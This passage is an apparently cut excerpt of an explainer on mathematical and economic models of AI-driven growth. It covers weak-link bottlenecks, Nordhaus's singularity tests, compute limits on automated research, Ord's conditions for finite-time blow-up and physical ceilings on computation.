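| 2% (about the size of the software industry) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | no limit |
| 33% (about half of all pay) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | no limit |
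| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row to represent a world in which AI does all purely cognitive work. At their preferred value of σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by less than a fifth.

The formula assumes that nobody changes jobs. If everyone from the 90 automated tasks moved to the remaining ten, each of those would have ten times as many workers, and output at σ = 0.5 would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. A redundant programmer can't immediately work as an electrician, so the real gain would fall between those two figures and would still be finite.

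Most of the gain also comes late. At σ = 0.5, automating the first half of the tasks only doubles output, while going from automating 99 to 99.9 per cent of them multiplies it by ten. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links".

### When machines can do everything

Once machines can do the last task as well, nothing in short supply remains to hold output down. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, K:

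Y = AK

If each machine produces output A and the economy reinvests a fraction s of that output, the number of machines grows at the rate sA, minus the rate at which they wear out. Later growth depends on A.

| What machines can do | What happens to technology | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of tasks | Unlimited progress on those tasks only | A large one-off rise, then growth at the pace of the remaining tasks |
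| Every task | No further progress | Steady exponential growth, at a higher rate if machines multiply fast enough |
| Every task | Improves by a fixed percentage a year | A growth rate that rises without limit, but finite output at every date |
| Every task, including research | Improves through the machines' own research | Hyperbolic growth |

The condition in the last row is easier to meet than the one for the software-driven explosion, where compute was fixed and r, the returns to research, had to be above 1. Here the economy can build more machines, and better technology makes them multiply faster. Output therefore reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive r, and harder research only delays that date.

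According to Jones and Tonetti, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) found that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks may prevent it otherwise. The bottleneck argument comes from the economist William Baumol's observation that activities whose productivity hardly improves take up a growing share of an economy's spending. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

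Baumol's observation also helps explain how growth stayed steady through a century of automation. Machines' share of income rises when they take over new tasks but, with σ below 1, falls when they get better at tasks they already do, because those tasks become cheaper. Jones and Tonetti credit Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024) with showing that the two effects can balance and keep growth constant, even when automation is far from complete.

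Hyperbolic growth does not strictly require machines to do everything. Suppose that they do all the research, but making goods takes both machines and people, with σ between them exactly 1. If the population is fixed,

dK/dt = sAK^α and dA/dt = δK^λ A^(1−β)

where α is the share of income that goes to machines. For machines to grow steadily, technology has to grow 1−α times as fast as they do. The research equation makes it grow r times as fast. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if r is above 1−α, the share of income that goes to people. That share was 58 per cent in American private business in 2023, on Jones and Tonetti's figures, and the economy-wide estimate of r was only about 0.3, which is too low. But the threshold drops as machines earn a larger share of income, so automation could eventually bring an economy past it without any improvement in research.

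### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a process in American data. He modelled an economy that combines labour with "information capital" such as computers and software. If σ between the two is above 1, information capital takes over production and the growth rate rises without limit, but if σ is below 1, better computers eventually make almost no difference.

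In Nordhaus's simulation, σ is 1.25, labour is constant and capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Wages also soar, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. The growth rate grows exponentially, as in Kurzweil's double exponential, so the simulation belongs in the third row of the table above. Output stays finite at every date, although Nordhaus calls the result a singularity.

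He then tested six predictions:

| Prediction | What Nordhaus measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Earlier estimates of σ and recent data | Ambiguous: σ is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Total factor productivity by decade since 1890 | Failed: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | All income not paid to labour, 1948–2015 | Passed: up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
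| Capital is growing faster than output | Ratio of capital to output since 1960 | Failed: the ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Its share of private assets | Passed |
| Official figures miss a digital boom | Productivity growth in industries outside information technology | Failed: no broad acceleration |

Two predictions passed, three failed and one was ambiguous. Nordhaus projected the two trends that passed forward to see when growth might exceed 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, this happens once capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Capital's share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

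Those dates come from extending recent trends at their recent pace, which is a poor way to time a process that is supposed to accelerate. The test of σ has a deeper problem, which Jones and Tonetti point out: the σ between tasks does not determine the elasticity between capital and labour once firms can automate more tasks. Capital may be a bad substitute for labour today because machines can't yet do certain jobs, and better AI would change that. The failed productivity test is harder to dismiss, though it shows only that no acceleration had begun by 2014.

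Consumer spending showed little sign of a boom either. Among 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to see their share of spending shrink slightly. Nordhaus estimated that this shift slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### What has changed since

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds others, including interest rates and energy use. In July 2026, two of its twelve indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral, and the Lab's researchers saw "no decisive evidence".

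The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were already rising. The researchers compare each indicator with the range they would expect if it had stayed around its 2010 level, so a long-running trend that merely continues can count as strong evidence. The indicators for growth in output, total factor productivity and output per hour were all neutral, so the pattern is much like the one Nordhaus found.

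The Lab dropped his test of the capital-output ratio because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. It might rise at first if machines accumulate before they raise output much, but it would fall if they later ran the economy on their own, because each machine would then produce more. The failure of that test is therefore weaker evidence than the stagnant productivity figures.

A rise in productivity would not by itself show that new technology was the cause. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour also rises when firms shed surplus hours after a downturn. Growth in American labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year through 2025, compared with 2013–19, while output growth barely changed. New technology could explain that, but so could a labour market returning to normal.

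### How fast are the weak links disappearing?

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had automated each one over the decades, a measurement they call "heroic". By this estimate, the share of tasks that people do in private business as a whole fell from 67 per cent in 1950 to 19 per cent in 2023, or about 1.7 per cent a year.

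With σ at 0.3, they find that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. The main benefit of automation was to move work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. That figure drops to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1. If ChatGPT's estimates of automation rates are double the true rates, the machines' lead could be as small as 0.1 points a year.

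They then built a model in which new ideas and automation speed each other up. In one version, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace seen in private business. In the other, they improve as fast as machines in the computer industry.

| | Private business pace | Computer industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people (points a year) | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Initial growth in income per person | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
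| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |
| Strength of feedback (acts like p) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The feedback in the last row acts like p in a simplified version of their model. At the computer industry's pace, the basic growth equation's formula, 1/(g(p−1)), gives infinite income after about 23 years. In the full simulation it takes about 40 years, a delay of less than two decades, because people still have to do a shrinking set of essential tasks (the weak links).

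At the private business pace, p is slightly below 1, so there is no singularity. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year for ever, growth would still rise very slowly towards a higher steady rate of 19 per cent a year. With a constant population, the same formula gives no long-run growth.

A p of 0.95 is also too close to 1 to be reassuring. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula links p to the rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks. If that rate were about 1.75 per cent a year instead of 1.7, p would be 1. An estimate based on ChatGPT's reading of industrial history isn't precise enough to distinguish between those rates.

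The simulations also vary whether the last tasks are automated. Machines may automate every task by some date, get ever closer without finishing, or leave 3 per cent of tasks to people for ever. At the private business pace, the three cases look the same for the next 75 years. In the third case, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their own tasks. Seventy-five years of growth data would therefore not show whether an explosion or near-stagnation lay ahead.

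Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that forecasts differ so widely largely because economists treat weak links as a serious constraint. Forecasts also differ on timing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, so it forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario it attributes to them. The past pace of automation is a sensible starting point for such forecasts, but it reflects machines that each did a few tasks. A system that could learn most jobs would remove many weak links at once.

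### Do experiments limit automated researchers?

Scarce inputs could also limit progress inside AI companies, where researchers need compute to run experiments as well as ideas about what to try. About half of Tadepalli's simulations ended in an explosion, but they covered only the replacement of human thinking by AI and left out compute for experiments. The share ending in an explosion would be lower if experiments were a serious bottleneck.

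A simple calculation shows how much depends on σ. Suppose compute makes up two-thirds of a research budget, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed.

| σ between researchers and compute | Increase in total research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 3 | about 200 times |

At σ = 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would raise research effort by only half. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic about research in general. It assumes a σ of 1, and it gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of American spending on research and development. A thousand times as much thinking would then produce about 126 times as much research effort.

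Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they call the first empirical estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, for frontier AI research. Their two models gave contradictory results. In the baseline model, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, so automated research could plausibly accelerate without more compute. The second model accounts for the growing amount of compute needed to run experiments at the scale of the largest models. It puts σ at about 0, which means extra researchers add little unless compute grows with them.

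The two models can give different values of σ for the same behaviour because one counts compute and the other counts experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company responds by buying a hundred times as much per researcher. A large response to a price change means a high σ, in this case 2. But suppose the largest models have also grown, so that a useful experiment now takes a hundred times as much compute. Each experiment is then ten times more expensive relative to pay, yet each researcher can run exactly as many as before. The ratio of experiments to researchers hasn't responded to the price, so σ is 0.

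The dispute depends on whether small experiments can guide progress on large models. If they can't, the size of the computer cluster limits the pace of progress. A cluster with room for 120 near-frontier experiments a year can run only 120, whether the company has a thousand researchers or 20 million. Evidence that the transformer brings much larger gains at high levels of compute supports the worry that small experiments aren't a good enough guide.

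Automated researchers could partly get around the limit by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping failing runs early and writing more efficient code, so that the same cluster tests more ideas. Part of the problem in Whitfill and Wu's alternative model also comes from the growth of frontier models, which would slow down if compute were fixed. These points suggest σ is unlikely to be exactly 0, but they don't show that it is above 1. Past data can't settle this either, because no company has had thousands of times more researchers for the same amount of compute. Whitfill and Wu say their data on research compute and wages are limited, and they plan randomised trials to get a better estimate.

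### Labour that an economy can build

The case for explosive growth despite bottlenecks begins with Kremer's feedback loop, in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. Falling birth rates broke this loop, but Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that AI could restore it. If AI systems can replace people in production and research, extra output can pay for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and more output.

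Economists call an input accumulable if reinvested output can increase it. Machines are accumulable, but human workers have not been since the demographic transition. If the economy could build its workers too, reinvestment would raise every input, as in Roodman's whole-number example. Davidson finds that many growth models, including those designed to explain steady growth, predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough.

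He considers the objections that limits to automation would stop this process and that no part of today's economy is growing explosively. He finds some of these objections partly convincing and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also thinks stagnation is highly plausible if population growth keeps slowing. Jones and Tonetti list Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) among several later works that also describe how automating the production of both goods and ideas could lead to explosive growth.

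Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, so his claim is weaker than a prediction of infinite growth. A one-off rise in output could meet that definition for a while. If machines took over 90 per cent of tasks and output rose tenfold over eight years, growth would average 33 per cent a year and then fall back. Scarce inputs and unautomated tasks could therefore prevent a singularity and still allow the fastest growth in history.

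More recent theory weakens the requirement that capital and labour be easy substitutes. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data, and data help firms to automate. Data bring diminishing returns but, unlike machines, never wear out. Either one alone gives only finite growth. Together, each raises the value of the other, and output becomes infinite in finite time without the high σ that Nordhaus's model needs. This is a theorem about a model rather than an estimate, but it shows that a σ below 1 in today's economy does not rule out a singularity.

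Physical work is the most obvious remaining bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night as tasks that people may do for decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid technological progress will relieve many physical limits by setting off an "industrial explosion", in which industry expands faster and faster. If robots and factories could build a copy of themselves in a year, industry would double every year. That growth would be exponential, and it would become hyperbolic only if better designs kept shortening the copying time.

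Robots would not help with tasks for which customers insist on a person, as they may in professional sport or some kinds of care. If such tasks made up 5 per cent of the economy and σ were 0.3, infinite productivity in everything else would raise output to about 3.6 times its current level, not counting the further gain from people moving into the remaining jobs.

By a measure from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, robots have so far not brought any industry closer to copying itself without people. The lab's researchers calculate how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. At 100 per cent, machines could reproduce the product without any human labour. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

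### Is thinking the main constraint?

A more sceptical view is that human thinking was never the main constraint on growth. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, yet people can now build aircraft and computers. On this view, they can do so because they have accumulated tools, energy supplies, materials, institutions and shared knowledge, each of which limits what the others can do. Individual cognitive ability is one constraint among many, so machines that exceed it would help growth without transforming it.

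People who think bottlenecks would prevent an explosion can point out that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, and that engineers and scientists use them everywhere. If a shortage of thinking were the main obstacle, growth should already have sped up. Nordhaus found that productivity growth has instead slowed since the 1950s.

Both arguments have gaps. Human brains have hardly changed in size, but their number has grown more than a thousandfold since the start of farming, and in Kremer's model that number drives invention. The weak-links model also predicts slow growth after the arrival of computers, as long as people still have to choose the problem and interpret the answer. A calculator a billion times faster than a person removes only one weak link, whereas an AI system that could do all the thinking in a project would remove many at once.

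Sceptics have a stronger case about what would happen next. Once thinking became cheap, the cost of everything else would matter more, and progress would depend on power stations, laboratories, mines and construction. An explosion would then need machines that can expand all of these too.

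## What does it mean when a model reaches infinity in finite time?

Modellers whose equations produce a singularity rarely expect it to happen. Ord isn't sure that anyone who studies intelligence explosions expects a real quantity to become infinite. They expect the model to stop matching reality before the singularity date, t*, as Solomonoff did with his own equations. Physicists often treat singularities in the same way, as signs that a model must break down and that some effect it leaves out must take over. On this reading, that effect has to start to matter by t*. The growing quantity could then level off gradually towards a ceiling or, as in Roodman's simulation with exhaustible resources, collapse.

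A model that must eventually fail can still be useful before then. Bacteria in a fresh dish multiply exponentially until food runs short, so an exponential model can still forecast the first few hours. A hyperbolic model usually fails sooner than an exponential one, but it can cover far more growth before it does. If the doublings in Chan and colleagues' example kept shrinking at the same rate, software efficiency would become infinite after 19 months. If efficiency could rise no more than a trillionfold, which is 40 doublings, the curve would reach that ceiling about a quarter of an hour before the singularity. The ceiling would replace infinity with a very large number but hardly change the timing.

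The same arithmetic shows that this curve would fail well before the ceiling. Its fortieth doubling would take about five minutes, and no developer could design, train and test a new AI system that fast. Ord therefore judges such models by how they perform before they fail. A hyperbola succeeds if it predicts growth in that period better than an equally simple curve and explains why growth speeds up.

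### How definite is the date?

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random. Each idea multiplies A by the same factor, and ideas come faster as A grows. A singularity still requires r to be above 1, but its date now depends on chance and on how large each idea is. The table uses Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β and a growth rate that would double A in 4.5 months if it stayed constant.

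| Effect of each idea on A | Average time to singularity (months) | Middle 90 per cent of cases (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 per cent | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 |
| Adds 10 per cent | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 |
| Doubles it | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 |

(The smooth equation gives 16.65 months with this starting rate. The figure of 19 months in Chan and colleagues' example comes from fixing the first doubling itself at 4.5 months.)

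Uncertainty about r widens the range much further. Li and colleagues drew r from a distribution matched to one published estimate, with a 90 per cent chance that r falls between 0.73 and 2.09. Among the cases with r above 1, the median wait for the smooth equation's singularity is 17.3 months, but 15 per cent of the waits exceed five years and 7 per cent exceed ten. Every one of these cases reaches a singularity, yet the average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 give enormously long waits. Li and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate their theorems and do not claim to forecast AI.

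### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the basic equation, dA/dt = kA^p, growth that outruns every exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from using a power of A. He puts a general function in its place:

dA/dt = f(A)

Growth is super-exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit as A grows. (The function also has to stay above zero, or A would get stuck.) A singularity requires more. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb from A0 to infinity takes

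t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The basic equation meets it only when p is above 1.

Now let f(A) be A log A, using natural logarithms. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which also rises without limit, if very slowly. A therefore never reaches infinity at a finite date. To find its path, write u for log A. The rate of change of u is (dA/dt)/A, which equals log A, or u itself. So log A grows exponentially, and

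A = A0^(e^t)

This is double-exponential growth. If A rises from 10 to 100 in some period, it reaches 10,000 after another such period, then 100 million, then 10^16.

| f(A) | How A grows | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | As the square of time | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A log A | Double-exponentially | No |
| A log A log log A | Triple-exponentially | No |
| A (log A)² | As e^(1/(t*−t)) | Yes |
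| A^1.001 | As 1/(t*−t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | As 1/(t*−t) | Yes |
| e^A | As −log(t*−t) | Yes |

If dA/dt = A log A, A stays finite at every finite time, but raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 produces a singularity. The path to infinity also depends on the equation. If dA/dt = e^A, growth lags behind every hyperbola until it catches up at the last instant. If dA/dt = A (log A)², A grows faster than every hyperbola, but less of its growth comes in the final moment.

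Ord thinks A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another's work. He later found that Kurzweil had proposed the same equation for a similar reason. But the range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, so any tendency for researchers to duplicate work or for ideas to get harder to find could move growth outside that range.

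A rising growth rate is weak evidence of a coming singularity. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the rate kept rising by ten points a month, the measure would be roughly e^(0.05t²) times its starting level after t months. It would have multiplied about 1,300 times after a year and about 3 trillion times after two, but it would still be finite at every date.

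### Feedback that takes time

Ord gives more weight to a different simplification, which is that a gain in A speeds up growth immediately in these equations. Real feedback takes time to travel around a loop. When a microphone is 30 metres from a speaker, each rise in volume takes about a tenth of a second to come back through the air, so the squeal builds up in steps too short to notice. In AI research, one trip around the loop can take months or years. Ord calls this delay the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

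The effect on the mathematics is drastic. Take dA/dt = A² with A starting at 1. The solution is A = 1/(1−t), which is infinite at t = 1. If each trip around the loop takes one unit of time instead, the gain arrives all at once:

next A = A + A²

The values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806 and 3,263,442. Each value after the first is the previous value plus that value's square, so all of them are finite. The middle version in the table below updates A ten times per unit of time, adding a tenth of A² each time.

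| Time | Instant feedback | Ten steps per unit of time | One step per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
| 2 | none | a number with 104 digits | 6 |

Shorter steps bring the path closer to the hyperbola, but no fixed step length produces a singularity. A faster-growing function doesn't produce one either. With e^A in place of A², the values become towers of exponentials but stay finite at every step.

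At the start of 2001, for example, the *Doomsday* hyperbola for human population was nearly 26 years from infinity. To follow it, the population would have had to double in 13 years, again in six and a half, and again in a little over three. A child born that year could just about have become a parent by the end of the 26 years. No matter how large families were or how much food there was, births could not have kept up with the curve to its end.

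This is also why Ord separates generation time from doubling time. In the one-step version, A doubles once on the first trip and nearly eleven times on the fifth, so its average doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at 1. Shrinking doubling times are enough for super-exponential growth, but a singularity requires the trips to get shorter.

### Ord's theorem

How much shorter must they get? Let T_n be the time taken by the nth trip and ΔA_n the amount it adds to A. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if

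- T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... has a finite total, and
- ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + ... grows to infinity.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, because infinitely many steps must fit into a finite time, as in Zeno's paradoxes. He calls the second the boundlessness condition. Both are necessary. If only finitely many trips fit in before a given date, their finite gains add up to a finite total. If infinitely many fit in but their gains have a finite sum, A stays bounded. When both conditions hold, A passes every finite level within a finite time.

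Solomonoff's series meets the Zeno condition because each trip takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many trips take a finite time. Trips of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ years, and so on, don't meet it. A million of them take about 14 years, and the total grows without limit. The condition is met if the trips take 1, ¼, 1/9 and 1/16 years, and so on, because infinitely many of them take about 1.64 years. The computer scientist Hans Moravec had found much the same threshold for machines that design faster machines. There is a singularity if speed rises as the square of the number of generations, but not if it rises only in proportion to that number.

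Neither condition can compensate for the other, so a loop without a singularity can grow far faster for decades than a loop with one. Suppose one loop's trips take 1, ½, ⅓ years and so on, and each trip multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, 8, 2048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years, yet this loop has no singularity. In another loop, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. There, A rises by about 230 in the first 90 years and becomes infinite ten or eleven years later.

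### A fixed delay in AI research

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to Jones's equation. Suppose that a better AI system joins the research workforce only after a delay D, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the best technology so far. Then

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) × (k A(t−D))^λ

where c and k are constants. They prove that A stays finite at every date, for any delay above zero and any value of r.

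The reason can be seen by dividing time into periods of length D, such as three months. In each period, the size of the workforce depends only on the finite number of systems that existed in the previous period. With the workforce already determined, A grows with an exponent of 1−β, which is below 1, so it cannot reach infinity before the period ends. The next period starts from a finite level, and the same argument applies.

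Growth can still be very fast with a delay. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows exponentially, doubling every D × log 2/log r. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Under Li and colleagues' starting values, A has risen only about tenfold after 16.65 months, when the version without a delay becomes infinite. After three years, A has risen nearly 5,000-fold, compared with 256-fold if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months.

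Li and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover a system with a second feedback channel that works instantly. For example, an AI company might wait months for each newly trained model but use some software improvements the same day. If those quick improvements could sustain growth alone, the delay in training would not prevent a singularity.

Ord replies that the quickest loops are also the narrowest. A replacement for today's most advanced chip-printing method could take decades to develop, and better pretraining takes months, while an AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. But repeatedly rewriting the scaffold around the same model would probably bring a few gains and then stop. More of the process could speed up if each new system made the next one faster to train, a case that Forethought has studied, but Ord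 expects training time to reach some minimum as well. This is an engineering judgement that no theorem guarantees. It seems safe to say that generation times can't fall to zero, since a signal takes time to cross a chip. How far they can fall is much less certain, and the minimum could be hours or months.

### Physical ceilings on computation

Even with no minimum generation time, A would have an upper limit if it measured anything physical. (Some measures can become infinite without a problem, such as the average time between errors in a system that stops making them.) In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the most that one kilogram of matter in a one-litre box could compute.

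Energy limits its speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, so it can perform at most

2E/πħ

operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If all the mass of the kilogram became usable energy, E would be about 9 × 10^16 joules and the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise this total, because each would have less energy and run more slowly. Entropy limits the memory, to about 2 × 10^31 bits.

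Nobody is likely to build this machine. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at around a billion degrees. Clearing errors fast enough to keep it reliable would also mean shedding heat at about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the sun. Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform at most about 10^40 operations per second, and getting data in and out would still be a serious problem.

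The speed of light is a further limit. A signal takes about ten billion times as long to cross Lloyd's one-litre computer as one of its bits takes to flip. The machine could do a vast number of operations at once, but it would gain much less speed on a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. The speed of light also limits any process spread over the planet. If Solomonoff's series continued, the 31st doubling would take about 0.059 seconds, less time than light needs to travel halfway round the Earth.

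The speed of light also limits growth beyond the solar system. Ord notes that expansion there would be slow and at most cubic, because the reachable volume grows as the cube of time. Cubic growth is slower than exponential growth and corresponds to p = ⅔ in the basic equation.

The largest ceiling comes from *Computational capacity of the universe*, in which Lloyd applied his method to all the matter in the universe. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites his result as at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits in the whole history of the universe. Starting from a single operation, it takes only about 399 doublings to reach 10^120.

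### Room before the ceilings

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much more AI can progress before reaching these limits. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | 40 |
| More efficient chips | 10^6 | 20 |
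| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 10^5 | 17 |
| Still more chips, with all the sun's energy | a further 10^9 | 30 |

The chip estimate uses the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. At that minimum, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought assumes ten erasures per arithmetic operation, which gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with roughly 10^13 for chips at the time. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle perform more operations per joule.

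The software estimate is much weaker. It assumes that everything a person learns in a lifetime takes about 10^24 operations and that training a future GPT-6 would take 10^29, which suggests that matching the brain's efficiency would give a 100,000-fold gain. Better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's could multiply that gain by another 10^4 to 10^10. The total ranges from 10^9 to 10^15, and the 10^12 estimate is the middle of that range in orders of magnitude. Forethought calls the whole analysis a rough research note.

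Growth could stop well before it reaches the limits set by physics. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use its computing power inefficiently. Training data may lack knowledge that people rarely write down. Some questions need experiments, and others, such as the long-run behaviour of chaotic systems, may be impossible for any reasoner to answer. Progress could also stall if the first AI systems have a weakness they can't fix in their successors. If an explosion ended at one of these limits, the resulting machines could be much less capable than the perfect reasoners that some discussions assume.

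For very steep growth, though, the exact height of the ceiling makes little difference to the timing. Suppose A starts at about 2.7 and initially grows at 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously. With p = 2, it becomes infinite after one year. Under the A log A equation, it never becomes infinite, but it passes 10^120 after 5.6 years. Exponential growth would take 275 years to reach that level. In practice, the gap between double-exponential and hyperbolic growth is small compared with the gap between either and exponential growth.

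### How an intelligence explosion might slow down

A limit on how fast A can grow changes the curve differently from a limit on A itself. If the generation time reaches a minimum, growth becomes exponential when each trip around the loop adds a fixed percentage to A, and linear when each trip adds a fixed amount. Ord finds the exponential case plausible and combines it with a limit on A to describe four phases.

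The table illustrates them with numbers, using the shrinking doubling times from Chan and colleagues' example. Suppose that each generation of AI doubles A, no generation can take less than a month, and the ceiling is a trillion times the starting level.

| Phase | What sets the pace | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Human researchers | A doubles every 4.5 months |
| Super-exponential | AI does more of the work and shortens each generation | Six doublings in about 15 months |
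| Faster exponential | The minimum generation time | A doubles every month |
| Plateau | The ceiling on A | Growth slows and stops |

The climb takes about four years after acceleration begins, leaving aside the slowdown near the top. The hyperbola would have reached infinity after 19 months, and steady doublings at the human pace would have taken 15 years. If each generation had to take at least three months, the climb would last about ten years. The minimum generation time therefore affects this path far more than the ceiling does, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times.

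The hyperbola fits only the second phase, and only while generations shorten at a regular rate. The date at which it reaches infinity falls early in the third phase, and nothing special happens then. Someone who had trusted the curve would have predicted the acceleration correctly but been wrong about how it would end.

Ord warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. A company six months behind the leader would be five years behind by the old measure, which could encourage a winner-take-all race. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived.

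## Is measured AI progress faster than exponential?

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, measures of AI progress should bend upward on a logarithmic axis. Some of them do, but they are harder to interpret than population figures because intelligence has no agreed unit equivalent to one person. The same series of AI systems can look linear on one scale, exponential on another and hyperbolic on a third.

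### One record on several scales

Chess programs are the simplest example of the problem. Researchers usually rate them on the Elo scale, where the best programs have gained points at a fairly steady pace. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. On the usual scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. If a program gains 50 points every year, it is therefore correct to say either that its rating grows linearly or that its strength grows exponentially, by 33 per cent a year.

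Taking a logarithm also turns double-exponential growth into plain exponential growth, so whether progress is "faster than exponential" depends on the scale. A singularity appears on both scales, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. Ord concludes that either scale will do when looking for a singularity, but anyone looking for super-exponential growth has to say which scale they mean and why.

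This reassurance fails when one of the measures has an upper limit. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures, which has no limit, or by its reliability, which can't exceed 100 per cent. Suppose an AI system gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and improves by two percentage points a month.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
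| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

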